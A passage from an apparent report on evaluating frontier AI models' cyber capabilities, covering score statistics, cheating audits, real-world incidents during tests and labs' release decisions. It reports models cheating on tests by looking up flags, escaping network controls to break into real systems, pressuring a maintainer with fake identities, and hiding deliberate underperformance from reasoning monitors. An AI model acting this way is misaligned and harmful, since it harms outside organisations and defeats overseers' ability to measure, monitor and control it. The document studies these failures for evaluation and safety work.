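| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | 51 |

On this reading, GPT-5.5 led Mythos Preview by three runs, and Mythos Preview's score fell by five runs between the two reports. Ordinary variation between two sets of runs would account for the whole drop, as would a single task that the model always solved in the first set and never in the second.

With 105 runs, a score near 70% has a standard error (its typical distance from the average over many repeats) of at most about 4.5 percentage points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of at most about 6.3 points. GPT-5.5's lead of 2.8 points is well within this range. Axios wrote that GPT-5.5 "outperformed" Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag tasks. GPT-5.5 did score higher, but the word suggests a firmer result than the scores support. The Decoder noted that the gap was within the margin of error.

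GPT-5.5's 19-point lead over GPT-5.4 is more convincing. It is nearly three times the standard error, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain it. The size of the lead on other expert tasks is less certain, because repeated runs don't measure how typical the 21 tasks are. A model that can use one particular technique may solve several of them on every run.

If AISI published results for each task, readers could compare the models more precisely by checking which tasks only one of them solved. From the averages alone, the fairest conclusion is that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equally good on these tasks and better than GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7. The figures don't show that Mythos Preview got worse during April.

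### When a score is a lower bound

A score is normally a lower bound on what the model could do on the same tasks. A model that solves a challenge without cheating has shown that it can, but one that fails doesn't necessarily lack the skill. It may have refused, used the wrong tool or run out of tokens, and better elicitation can turn some of these failures into successes.

The bound is most useful when the tester has tried hard to raise the score. If a new scaffold, a larger budget and a version without safeguards all produce the same score, the model is probably close to its limit on that suite. The limit could be much higher if the score was still rising at the largest budget tested.

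A score can be too high, though. The agent may have cheated or remembered the solution, or the tester may have given it hints that an attacker wouldn't have. Luck can also raise a score when there are few runs. A model that succeeded in 3 of 10 runs may have a true success rate of only 11%, so the lower bound on its reliability should be the bottom of the confidence interval instead of the score.

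Choosing the best of several results has a similar effect. Suppose a tester runs ten equally good scaffolds once on each of 20 tasks, and each scaffold has a 50% chance of solving any given task. The highest of the ten scores will average about 67% by chance. A tester can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another.

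## Checking that a solved challenge was really solved

The scoring program accepts a correct flag whether the model broke into a server or copied the flag from a blog post. Testers therefore have to check how a model got each flag before they treat its score as evidence of hacking ability. Besides the pass rate, which counts every run that ends with the correct flag, they can report a solve rate, which leaves out the runs with cheating.

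### What counts as cheating

Cheating means trying to get the flag in a way that the rules forbid or that bypasses the skill the tester wants to measure. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, describe two forms. In solution contamination, the model finds the answer during the test, for example in an online write-up. In grader gaming, it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. Neither form requires an intention to deceive. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a post from July 2026, uses "cheating" for any shortcut that goes outside the task's scope or breaks its rules.

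An unexpected solution isn't necessarily cheating. In ExploitGym, for example, the models that switched to a different flaw lost credit under the stricter count, but they had still carried out a real attack.

A case from CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench is harder to classify. GPT-4o was meant to exploit a known flaw to send a server into an endless loop. Instead, it sent the server so much data that the server stopped responding, and the scoring program recorded a success. This would have been enough for an attacker who wanted the site offline, but flooding a server takes little skill and does not show that the model can exploit the flaw. CAISI counts such runs as cheating, although its instructions at the time did not say that the model had to use the flaw.

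In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode let models read documentation and look up general techniques, but counted searching for a particular contest's write-ups as cheating. They also distinguished between reading the flag on the target after breaking in, which is the point of the exercise, and finding a copy in the agent's own sandbox.

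### Why the audits disagree

CAISI searched its old test records and found four runs, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, in which the model had solved a Cybench challenge by finding the flag or a walkthrough online. In April 2026, Stein, Brown and colleagues found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, according to Kouremetis and colleagues.

AISI looked for attempts to cheat in 475 runs of its own cyber tests for each of five models. The Decoder reported rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Kouremetis and colleagues found much more cheating when they ran 22 models once on each of 23 Cybench challenges of medium difficulty. Without instructions against cheating, 21 of the models cheated at least once, and 37.1% of passes involved cheating.

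These percentages measure different things. CAISI divided successful cheats by all runs, Stein and colleagues divided them by successful runs, and AISI divided attempts by all runs. The Dreadnode counts are enough to calculate all three. Models tried to cheat in 167 of the 506 runs without instructions against cheating, and 78 of the 210 passes involved cheating.

| Audit | What it measured | Result | Same measure at Dreadnode |
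|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Successful cheats, as a share of all runs | 0.3% | 15.4% |
| Stein, Brown and colleagues | Successful cheats, as a share of successful runs | 3.4% | 37.1% |
| AISI | Attempts to cheat, as a share of all runs | 7.8–14.1% | 33.0% |

Different denominators explain only part of the disagreement. On the same measure, Dreadnode's rate is still about 50 times CAISI's, 11 times Stein and colleagues', and two to four times AISI's.

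Internet access probably explains much of the gap with CAISI. Dreadnode gave every agent tools for searching the web and opening pages, and 161 of the 167 runs with cheating involved the web. CAISI's agents could also reach the internet, but through general programming tools, and only o3 and GPT-5 found solutions this way. Many of Dreadnode's models were also newer and may have been better at finding write-ups.

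The definitions of cheating also differ. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a search for a write-up as cheating even if it found nothing useful. If the model then solved the challenge properly, they still recorded the run as a cheated pass. The 37.1% therefore includes an unknown number of flags that models found legitimately. CAISI counted only runs in which the cheating worked, so it left out, for example, guesses at the flag. Every model tried guessing on at least one challenge, but it never succeeded.

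Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other testers' instructions may already have suppressed some cheating. That could help explain the gap with AISI, whose tasks have rules. When the Dreadnode researchers added an ordinary instruction not to cheat, the share of runs with a cheating attempt fell to 18.6%, much closer to AISI's highest rate. But differences in instructions don't explain the gap with CAISI, which had also failed to tell models not to look up Cybench flags.

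CAISI and AISI describe their figures as lower bounds because their tools may have missed some cheating. None of the four rates can be used to estimate how often models cheat in general. Each rate is useful mainly for correcting scores from the same test.

### What a cheated pass says about ability

In the Dreadnode runs without instructions against cheating, the average pass rate was 41.5% and the average solve rate was 26.1%, a difference that Kouremetis and colleagues call inflation. The most extreme case was GPT-5.4, which passed ten challenges but solved only two of them without cheating.

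The pass rate overstates what the models demonstrated, but they may still have had the skills. With the ordinary instruction not to cheat, GPT-5.4 passed 11 challenges, nine of them cleanly. Claude Opus 4.8's clean solves rose from eight to 20.

The totals show the same pattern. The researchers excluded Grok 4.20 from the results with the ordinary instruction because it had ended most of its runs without trying. The other 21 models passed 205 challenges without the instruction and 204 with it, while their clean solves rose from 130 to 174. Much of the cheating therefore seems to have saved the models work rather than made up for a lack of ability.

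A low solve rate can therefore falsely reassure a laboratory deciding whether a model is dangerous. Counting every cheated pass as a failure would have made Opus 4.8 look less than half as capable as it proved to be. Closing the shortcut and running the challenge again is better. A model may also perform below its ability because it recognises a test, and checking the solved challenges won't reveal this.

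The results for individual models are less certain because each model attempted each challenge once under each instruction. The researchers estimate that chance could change a model's total by about four challenges out of 23.

### Flags without a visible attack

A tester can apply a stricter standard by giving credit only if the record of the run contains an attack that led to the flag. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) applied this standard to 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges from four public suites. The share of recovered flags that met it ranged from 62% on Cybench to 87% on the highest-scoring suite. Counting only these flags lowered each model's score by 17.4% to 22.6% and changed the ranking of the models.

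But a flag that fails this standard may still be legitimate. Some easy challenges leave the flag where a player can simply read it, which is more a flaw in the challenge than in the model's conduct. Human reviewers examined all 127 cases in which the flag first appeared in the model's reasoning, and concluded that the model had worked out the flag in 115 and remembered it from training in nine. Deciphering a message by reasoning is a fair way to solve a cryptography challenge, but it leaves no attack in the record, so it doesn't count toward the stricter score.

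### Clear rules and stricter prompts

The easiest remedy is to tell the model what it may not do. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench did not require the model to use the flaw it had been given. They also limited it to the files and information provided, which was too strict, because CAISI thought it reasonable for a model to download the target's source code, as a human researcher would. The new rules, which appear in CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, allow this but forbid looking up an exploit. They also count it as a failure if the model knocks out the server by any means other than the given flaw.

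Overly strict rules make a test less useful because a model that follows them may fail a task it could do in reality. Ambiguous rules make it harder to compare models, since one may try a questionable approach that another avoids. CAISI found that clearer rules led to fewer false alarms when it reviewed the records.

Kouremetis and colleagues measured how much such instructions help. In the ordinary version, they told the model to solve the challenge legitimately, without searching for the solution or reading the flag from the test's files. In the stricter version, they listed the forbidden actions and warned that the run was monitored and that cheating would mean automatic failure.

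| Instruction | Runs with an attempt to cheat | Passes that involved cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 37.1% |
| Ordinary | 18.6% | 14.7% |
| Strict | 8.5% | 5.9% |

The stricter wording reduced cheating but barely changed the number of clean solves. The 21 models that can be compared solved 174 challenges cleanly with the ordinary instruction and 173 with the strict one.

Eight models still had at least one cheated pass under the strict instruction. Cheating through the web fell from 161 runs to 25, but looking for the answer in the test's own files and systems rose from 15 runs to 20. Seven models did this only after the researchers added the strict instruction. In seven runs, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

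### Closing the network

A model without an internet connection can't download a write-up. On another benchmark, CTFusion, Milner and colleagues reported that adding web search raised an agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and that several of its flags came from public solutions. Some of the increase may have come from legitimate research, though.

Models also use the internet for legitimate purposes in these tests. CAISI found that they mostly used it to install software, and sometimes to read documentation or look up the factors of large numbers for a cryptography challenge. It therefore decided to run its coding tests fully offline but let models in cyber tests install software and visit a list of approved sites. This keeps most of the realism but requires someone to maintain the list.

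A closed network doesn't help if the answer is already inside the sandbox. CAISI found that it had left a Cybench flag in a configuration file that agents could read. Closing the network also doesn't stop a model from using memorized solutions, and it works only if the model can't get out of the sandbox.

### Reviewing the transcripts

Testers find most of these problems by reading transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did in each run. The Dreadnode study produced about 168,000 messages, far more than a few people could read closely. So a language model usually reads everything first, and testers then check the suspicious cases.

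CAISI improved its automated reviewers by giving them the official solution to each challenge. Without it, they often misclassified honest solutions as cheating, because flags can be hidden in many ways. CAISI also combines the verdicts of several reviewers, since each makes occasional mistakes. CAISI recommends adding an automated judge to the scoring if rule-breaking is common, so that a run that breaks the rules fails even if the flag is correct.

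Kouremetis and colleagues found that their automated judge overlooked cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages. They added a program that searched for suspicious words and commands. When the program and the judge disagreed, they asked the judge to look again, and a person settled any remaining disagreements.

Keyword searches don't work well alone because the same command can be honest analysis in one run and a shortcut in another. Milner and colleagues tried a simple keyword search, which flagged 28.2% of the recoveries with a visible attack and 29.0% of those without one. Their full method did much better. Security researchers rechecked a sample of 92 runs without seeing the method's verdicts, and agreed with 93.5% of the solves it had judged genuine and 86.7% of the cases where it had found no attack.

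Asking the model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning either, so a reviewer needs to read their actions too.

AISI says it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated them. This review adds work when testers may have only days. If a laboratory's release date leaves no time for review, the first scores the laboratory receives will be unreviewed pass rates.

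### When tests reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models had attacked real systems during cyber tests. The models ran with their safeguards against misuse reduced or switched off, as is usual in tests of ability. Shortcuts that would normally have only invalidated a score affected people outside the test.

In July, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that the models were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass ExploitGym. OpenAI said more broadly that they were trying to solve the evaluation problem.

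OpenAI had an earlier warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. Someone had to act on the alert, so better detection alone would not have been enough here.

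OpenAI has since decided to restrict network access in its tests, isolate risky projects and monitor models' reasoning more closely, with alerts to staff within 30 minutes, CyberScoop reports. OpenAI also plans regular automated security testing of its research infrastructure, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The report concludes that OpenAI's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe.

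**Anthropic's incidents.** OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompt stated that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor Irregular had left the connection open, so the models did not have to break out of the test environment.

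In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the last, an internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic's first review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, because the automated search had overlooked a set of transcripts. After finding it, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic found no other case as serious.

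Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In September it said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote. It had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger evidence that the systems were real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as a combination of biased reasoning and recklessness.

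When Anthropic tested one of its new monitors on the old transcripts, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's monitors built to block actions during a run reliably caught such behaviour.

Anthropic paused some of its cyber tests while it changed how they work. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), tests now run without internet access by default, and staff should verify this before each evaluation. They should also confirm the challenge has a solution, since models that can't finish a task often look for another way. The prompt should state which systems the model may attack and tell it not to use the internet, instead of claiming there is no connection. A monitor watches each run and can stop it. Anthropic asks outside testers of models with reduced cyber safeguards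 to follow the same practices.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on two simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

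In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI had misconfigured some prompts so that the task appeared to have no solution within the rules. This may have encouraged the behaviour, but it can't be the whole explanation, because some agents did the same when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

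AISI found ten such runs in 122, and Anthropic found six in 141,006. AISI was running one hard challenge with internet access, while Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude might have found a connection. The difference in rates therefore does not show that the models AISI tested were far more reckless than Anthropic's.

AISI's security team noticed the problem only because its general monitoring detected unusual data leaving the system. The institute is now adding monitors that can block an action during a test, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It also requires a specific reason for internet access, and had switched that access off by the time it tested the Astra models on Zero Energy.

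## Turning results into a release decision

After checking which challenges a model really solved, a laboratory has to apply its safety framework to the results. OpenAI's thresholds for cybersecurity contain no test scores, so its experts have to judge whether the evidence meets them. They also have to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

### How the frameworks define danger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes an existing obstacle to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful to attackers.

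A model can reach Critical in either of two ways. It can find zero-days of all severity levels and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention, in many critical real-world systems that are hardened (given stronger defences by their owners). Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI can release a model rated High or Critical, but only after it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model is rated Critical, the company must also minimise the risks during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

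The definitions don't specify how many systems count as "many", how strong a hardened target's defences must be, or how often an attack has to succeed. Two careful experts could therefore reach different ratings from the same results.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an indicative threshold for each test for the High level in biology, but none for the cyber tests. On a set of virology questions, for example, the threshold is 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 55.78%. Astra exceeded three of the four biology thresholds, but the results weren't conclusive because two of those tests may be saturated. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution.

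A company that sets a numerical threshold commits in advance to what result would change its mind. But the number can quickly become outdated, as it would have on OpenAI's CTF challenges, where the top score nearly tripled in three months. A written description takes longer to become outdated and leaves the company more discretion.

Other companies also described dangerous outcomes instead of setting pass marks, at least in the frameworks they published in 2025. A model reached Google DeepMind's threshold if it gave attackers enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional severe harm. The company also set "alert thresholds" on its own tests, designed so that a model would cross them before it became that dangerous. A high score therefore led to a closer look instead of an automatic rating. Google reported the same year that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for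 cyberattacks but had not reached the dangerous level.

Meta's framework listed outcomes such as the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network. If a model would uniquely enable such an outcome, Meta would stop developing it. If the model would help significantly without enabling the outcome, Meta would hold back the release until it had reduced the risk. Anthropic's policy had formal thresholds for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research, but none for hacking, which it listed as an ability that needed further investigation. Companies revise these documents often, so readers need the version in force when a company gave a rating to understand what the rating meant.

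### What a pass or a fail can show

A CTF suite is useful as a fairly cheap screen for identifying which models need closer study. Most of the challenges are easier than a real attack, so failing them is stronger evidence that a model can't carry one out than passing them is that it can.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that 20% of new models are dangerous. Dangerous models pass the test 95% of the time, and harmless ones pass it 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

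| | Pass | Fail | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Harmless models | 480 | 320 | 800 |
| Share that is dangerous | 28% | 3% | 20% |

A fail lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 3%. A pass raises it only to about 28%, because many harmless models also pass.

The same calculation works for any test if it starts from the odds of danger, which here are 1 to 4:

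odds after the result = odds before × (chance of this result for a dangerous model ÷ chance of this result for a harmless model)

A pass multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6, which changes them only slightly, while a fail multiplies them by 0.05 ÷ 0.40, or one eighth.

If dangerous and harmless models pass equally often, the fraction is 1 and the test provides no information. This happens when a suite becomes saturated. If 95% of harmless models also passed, the chance of danger would stay at 20% whether a model passed or failed.

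With a very hard test, by contrast, a laboratory learns more from a pass than from a fail. If half of all dangerous models pass but only 2% of harmless ones do, a pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 86%, while a fail lowers it only to about 11%. A laboratory therefore needs easy tests to clear weak models and hard, realistic ones to establish that a strong model is dangerous.

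A fail is reassuring only if dangerous models nearly always pass. If poor tools or a small token budget cut their pass rate from 95% to 60%, which is also the pass rate of harmless models, a fail would leave the chance of danger unchanged at 20%. Elicitation therefore matters most when a laboratory wants to conclude that its model is safe.

A model could also fail on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not detect covert underperformance reliably. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is evidence that it can hide its abilities but doesn't show whether it would do so unprompted.

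The example simplifies real decisions, because danger is a matter of degree and nobody knows before the test what share of new models is dangerous. But it still explains why laboratories gave CTF scores less weight as their models improved.

### From CTF scores to a precautionary rating

OpenAI's ratings over about a year show this shift.

| Date | Model | Decision | Main evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
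| December 2025 | Future models | Plan as if each could be High | CTF scores of 27%, then 76% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treat as High | Precaution |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | High, not Critical | No autonomous attacks from start to finish on hardened targets |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cannot rule out Critical | Early internal tests and expert assessments |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Benchmarks and attacks supervised by experts |
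| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Critical | Internal and outside tests |

OpenAI's models scored higher on CTF tests in late 2025, but the company did not treat either GPT-5 or GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as High. It decided instead to prepare for and test each new model as though it could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

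This was a reasonable use of the scores. A model that fails nearly three quarters of the challenges offers some reassurance, while one that solves three quarters offers much less. But the higher score didn't establish that the model had the abilities described under High. Infosecurity Magazine says those abilities range from helping with complex intrusions to developing zero-day exploits, both of which go well beyond solving self-contained puzzles.

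In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and as a precaution treated it as High in cybersecurity, the first model it had treated this way. Under a precautionary rating, a company adds safeguards unless it has evidence that the model is not dangerous, whereas an ordinary rating waits for evidence that it is. The precautionary approach suits a period when models pass the screening tests but nobody has yet shown what they can do in a real attack. However, some of the safeguards may be unnecessary and get in the way of legitimate users.

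OpenAI relied more on judgement when it rated GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* explains that Sol could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not autonomously carry out attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, so OpenAI rated it High.

Yet Irregular found that Sol could discover and exploit serious zero-days in several real systems. The two findings are compatible if those systems were not hardened enough, or if there were too few of them to count as "many". The framework doesn't define "hardened" or "many" precisely enough for an outsider to check whether either explanation holds.

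### How Astra became Critical

OpenAI acted on Astra before it had complete results. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, explained that results from the previous few days, together with expert assessments, had led OpenAI to conclude the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities.

That was enough for OpenAI to begin applying safeguards to the model's development. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It also began monitoring Astra for risky actions wherever it worked as an agent, including in training and tests.

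Eleven days later, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training rewards the behaviour that succeeds.) Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time and resumed on 28 August. Many other tasks involving Astra had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

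OpenAI said it slowed down because of both the early evidence about Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. In its September announcement, OpenAI linked the two-week pause specifically to the break-in. Without that incident, the test results might have led to a shorter pause or none.

OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. In June, staff looked into a warning and let the evaluation continue. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

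On 1 September OpenAI replaced "cannot rule out" with a definite Critical rating. The public benchmarks alone could not justify this change, because contamination may have inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, and exploiting known flaws doesn't show that a model can find unknown ones. The test with recent V8 flaws provided stronger evidence, since Astra found and used two zero-days that nobody had pointed out to it.

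The tests supervised by experts matched the definition of Critical most closely. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and common research tools, and let it direct up to 64 other agents. The experts watched for safety problems and checked the results but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Besides its attack on a browser, Astra found several unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened operating system. Within 12 hours it had a working attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

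This is strong evidence about a browser and an operating system, but the definition requires "many" systems. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A strict reader could have concluded that Astra fell short of Critical.

OpenAI seems to have read the threshold more loosely. When it explained the rating, it referred to exploits "across many well-protected systems" but left out the requirement that they cover all levels of severity. The looser reading led to the more cautious rating here, but the same flexibility could help a company keep a dangerous model below the threshold.

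### Why OpenAI released a Critical model

OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing the Critical rating. The rating describes what the model can do without safeguards, but the release depended on whether the safeguards reduced the risk enough. OpenAI considered whether Astra could cause severe harm, either by helping criminals carry out attacks or by taking actions that nobody had authorised.

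To reduce misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could still succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be about 36%.

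That calculation leaves out the other safeguards. Separate classifiers look for abuse, and Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. OpenAI also planned to give a small group of testers access for advanced security work first, and to extend it later to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI did not say in the announcement how low the refusal rate would have had to be for it to delay the release.

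The evidence about unauthorised actions included a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting targets, called honeypots, in the surrounding systems. Without the public product's safeguards, Sol tried to attack the honeypots in 56% of the tests where it was told to develop exploits, while Astra never did.

A perfect result here can mislead in the same way as a pass on a saturated suite. A model that recognises the test may behave well in it even if it would not elsewhere. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the system card saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The note listed evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, as one of the limitations.

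OpenAI also relied on monitoring to catch harmful actions that training had failed to prevent. But the company's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Monitors that saw both the model's reasoning and its actions did much better than those that saw only its reasoning, though Astra sometimes evaded the monitors that saw both when instructed to.

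### What changed with GPT-6.2

On 5 November OpenAI released another Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, this time only to a small group of vetted customers. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the limits that researchers set.

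Twelve days later, OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The company rated both models Critical and offered them to ordinary paying customers. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, in a test with recent flaws in Chrome and V8, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, GPT-6.2 Sol in 50.5% and GPT-6 Astra in 31.5%.

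OpenAI earlier reported 39.0% for GPT-6 Astra on its set of recent V8 flaws. The test or its settings have probably changed since then, so only the three newer figures should be compared with each other. Sol's result is the most striking because Sol is the lighter model for everyday work and costs developers a quarter as much as Astra.

Other evidence points to less progress. Irregular's 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved, and thezvi reads Irregular's results as showing no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. He also suggests that OpenAI may need a level above Critical. Without one, the rating can't reflect further increases in ability, and the only open question at each release is whether the safeguards are sufficient.

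In early tests, both GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI made them refuse more high-risk requests by default. It acknowledged that this would hamper some legitimate research and make the models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. At launch, OpenAI planned to offer a version of Astra with fewer cyber refusals only to a smaller, separately approved group, through a programme called Daybreak Red.

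PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* objected that OpenAI had restricted its best cyber model because of the risk, then put models with comparable abilities on sale to the public two weeks later. It concluded that banks must assume attackers have the same tools as defenders.

The objection is fair if it refers to the underlying models, but ordinary customers get them with the extra refusals. How much the refusals help depends on how long the safeguards can withstand a determined attacker. AISI's staff got around those on GPT-5.5 in six hours. GPT-5.5 was an older model with weaker protections, but a bank would still be wise to plan for the possibility that PYMNTS describes.

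### Restricting access or restricting use

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for defensive security work instead of releasing it to everyone. OpenAI later restricted GPT-6 Cyber in much the same way. It let ordinary customers use Astra and GPT-6.2 but limited the help they could get with hacking.

Restricting access to approved organisations is safer if the refusals are unreliable, because strangers can't try jailbreaks on a model they can't reach. This protection depends on the organisations keeping their accounts secure. The restriction also excludes the many people who would use the model for harmless work, as well as unapproved defenders.

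CTF scores don't determine which approach a company takes. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did about equally well on AISI's tests, yet Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, and OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 commercially.

Tests of exploitation give a better reason for treating the two models differently. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at turning a flaw into a working attack, which a company looking only at the CTF scores would have missed. That skill matters in serious attacks, but GPT-5.5's weaker result doesn't show that it was safe to sell.

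### Can a company judge its own model?

The company that wants to sell a model also writes the thresholds, chooses most of the tests, interprets the results and decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. It has a financial interest in the outcome at every stage, and vague terms such as "many" and "sufficiently" make it easier for the company to judge in its own favor.

OpenAI's internal checks only partly address this concern. Under its framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. A sceptical adviser can therefore slow a release, but no one outside the company has to approve it.

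OpenAI can also change the rules. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). There were good reasons to update a document that mostly dated from 2023, but it is awkward for a company to rewrite its rules just as they begin to constrain it.

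The law doesn't yet replace the company's judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the EU's AI Act. It notes that the Preparedness Framework, a separate document, may define catastrophic risk differently. A Critical rating is therefore OpenAI's own category, not a legal one.

OpenAI replies that it works with outside experts, publishes its conclusions and slows down when the evidence requires it. It disclosed its suspicion about Astra before it had finished testing the model, and it says the new security measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It intends to involve outside organisations as its approach develops. It also argues that defenders should have capable models so they can find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

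The reply is fairly convincing about the capability rating. If OpenAI had only wanted to release Astra quickly, it could have cited Irregular's results on fully hardened targets and rated the model High. Instead it chose Critical, which required more work. A Critical rating may also be good advertising for a security product, so the choice doesn't prove that OpenAI acted selflessly, but it did cause delays.

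The reply is weaker on whether the safeguards are sufficient, because OpenAI made that judgement itself and could end the delays by deciding that they were. OpenAI could answer part of the objection by publishing its criteria before the tests begin. The criteria for the rating could include how many hardened targets a model must defeat, in how many attempts and with what budget. The criteria for release could include how often outside testers may get past the safeguards. OpenAI would still have to use judgement in difficult cases, but outsiders could see when it departed from its criteria.

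## Tests by governments and outside contractors

Companies also let government institutes and hired contractors test some models before release. These testers bring their own challenges, which partly addresses the objection that a company judges its own model. But they can test only what the company lets them use, and few have the power to delay a release.

### How an outside test works

Outside testers need an agreement with the developer, because they can't run an unreleased model without the developer's help. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the American and British government testers as voluntary. Any such agreement has to specify which version the tester gets and for how long, who receives the findings, and who may publish them.

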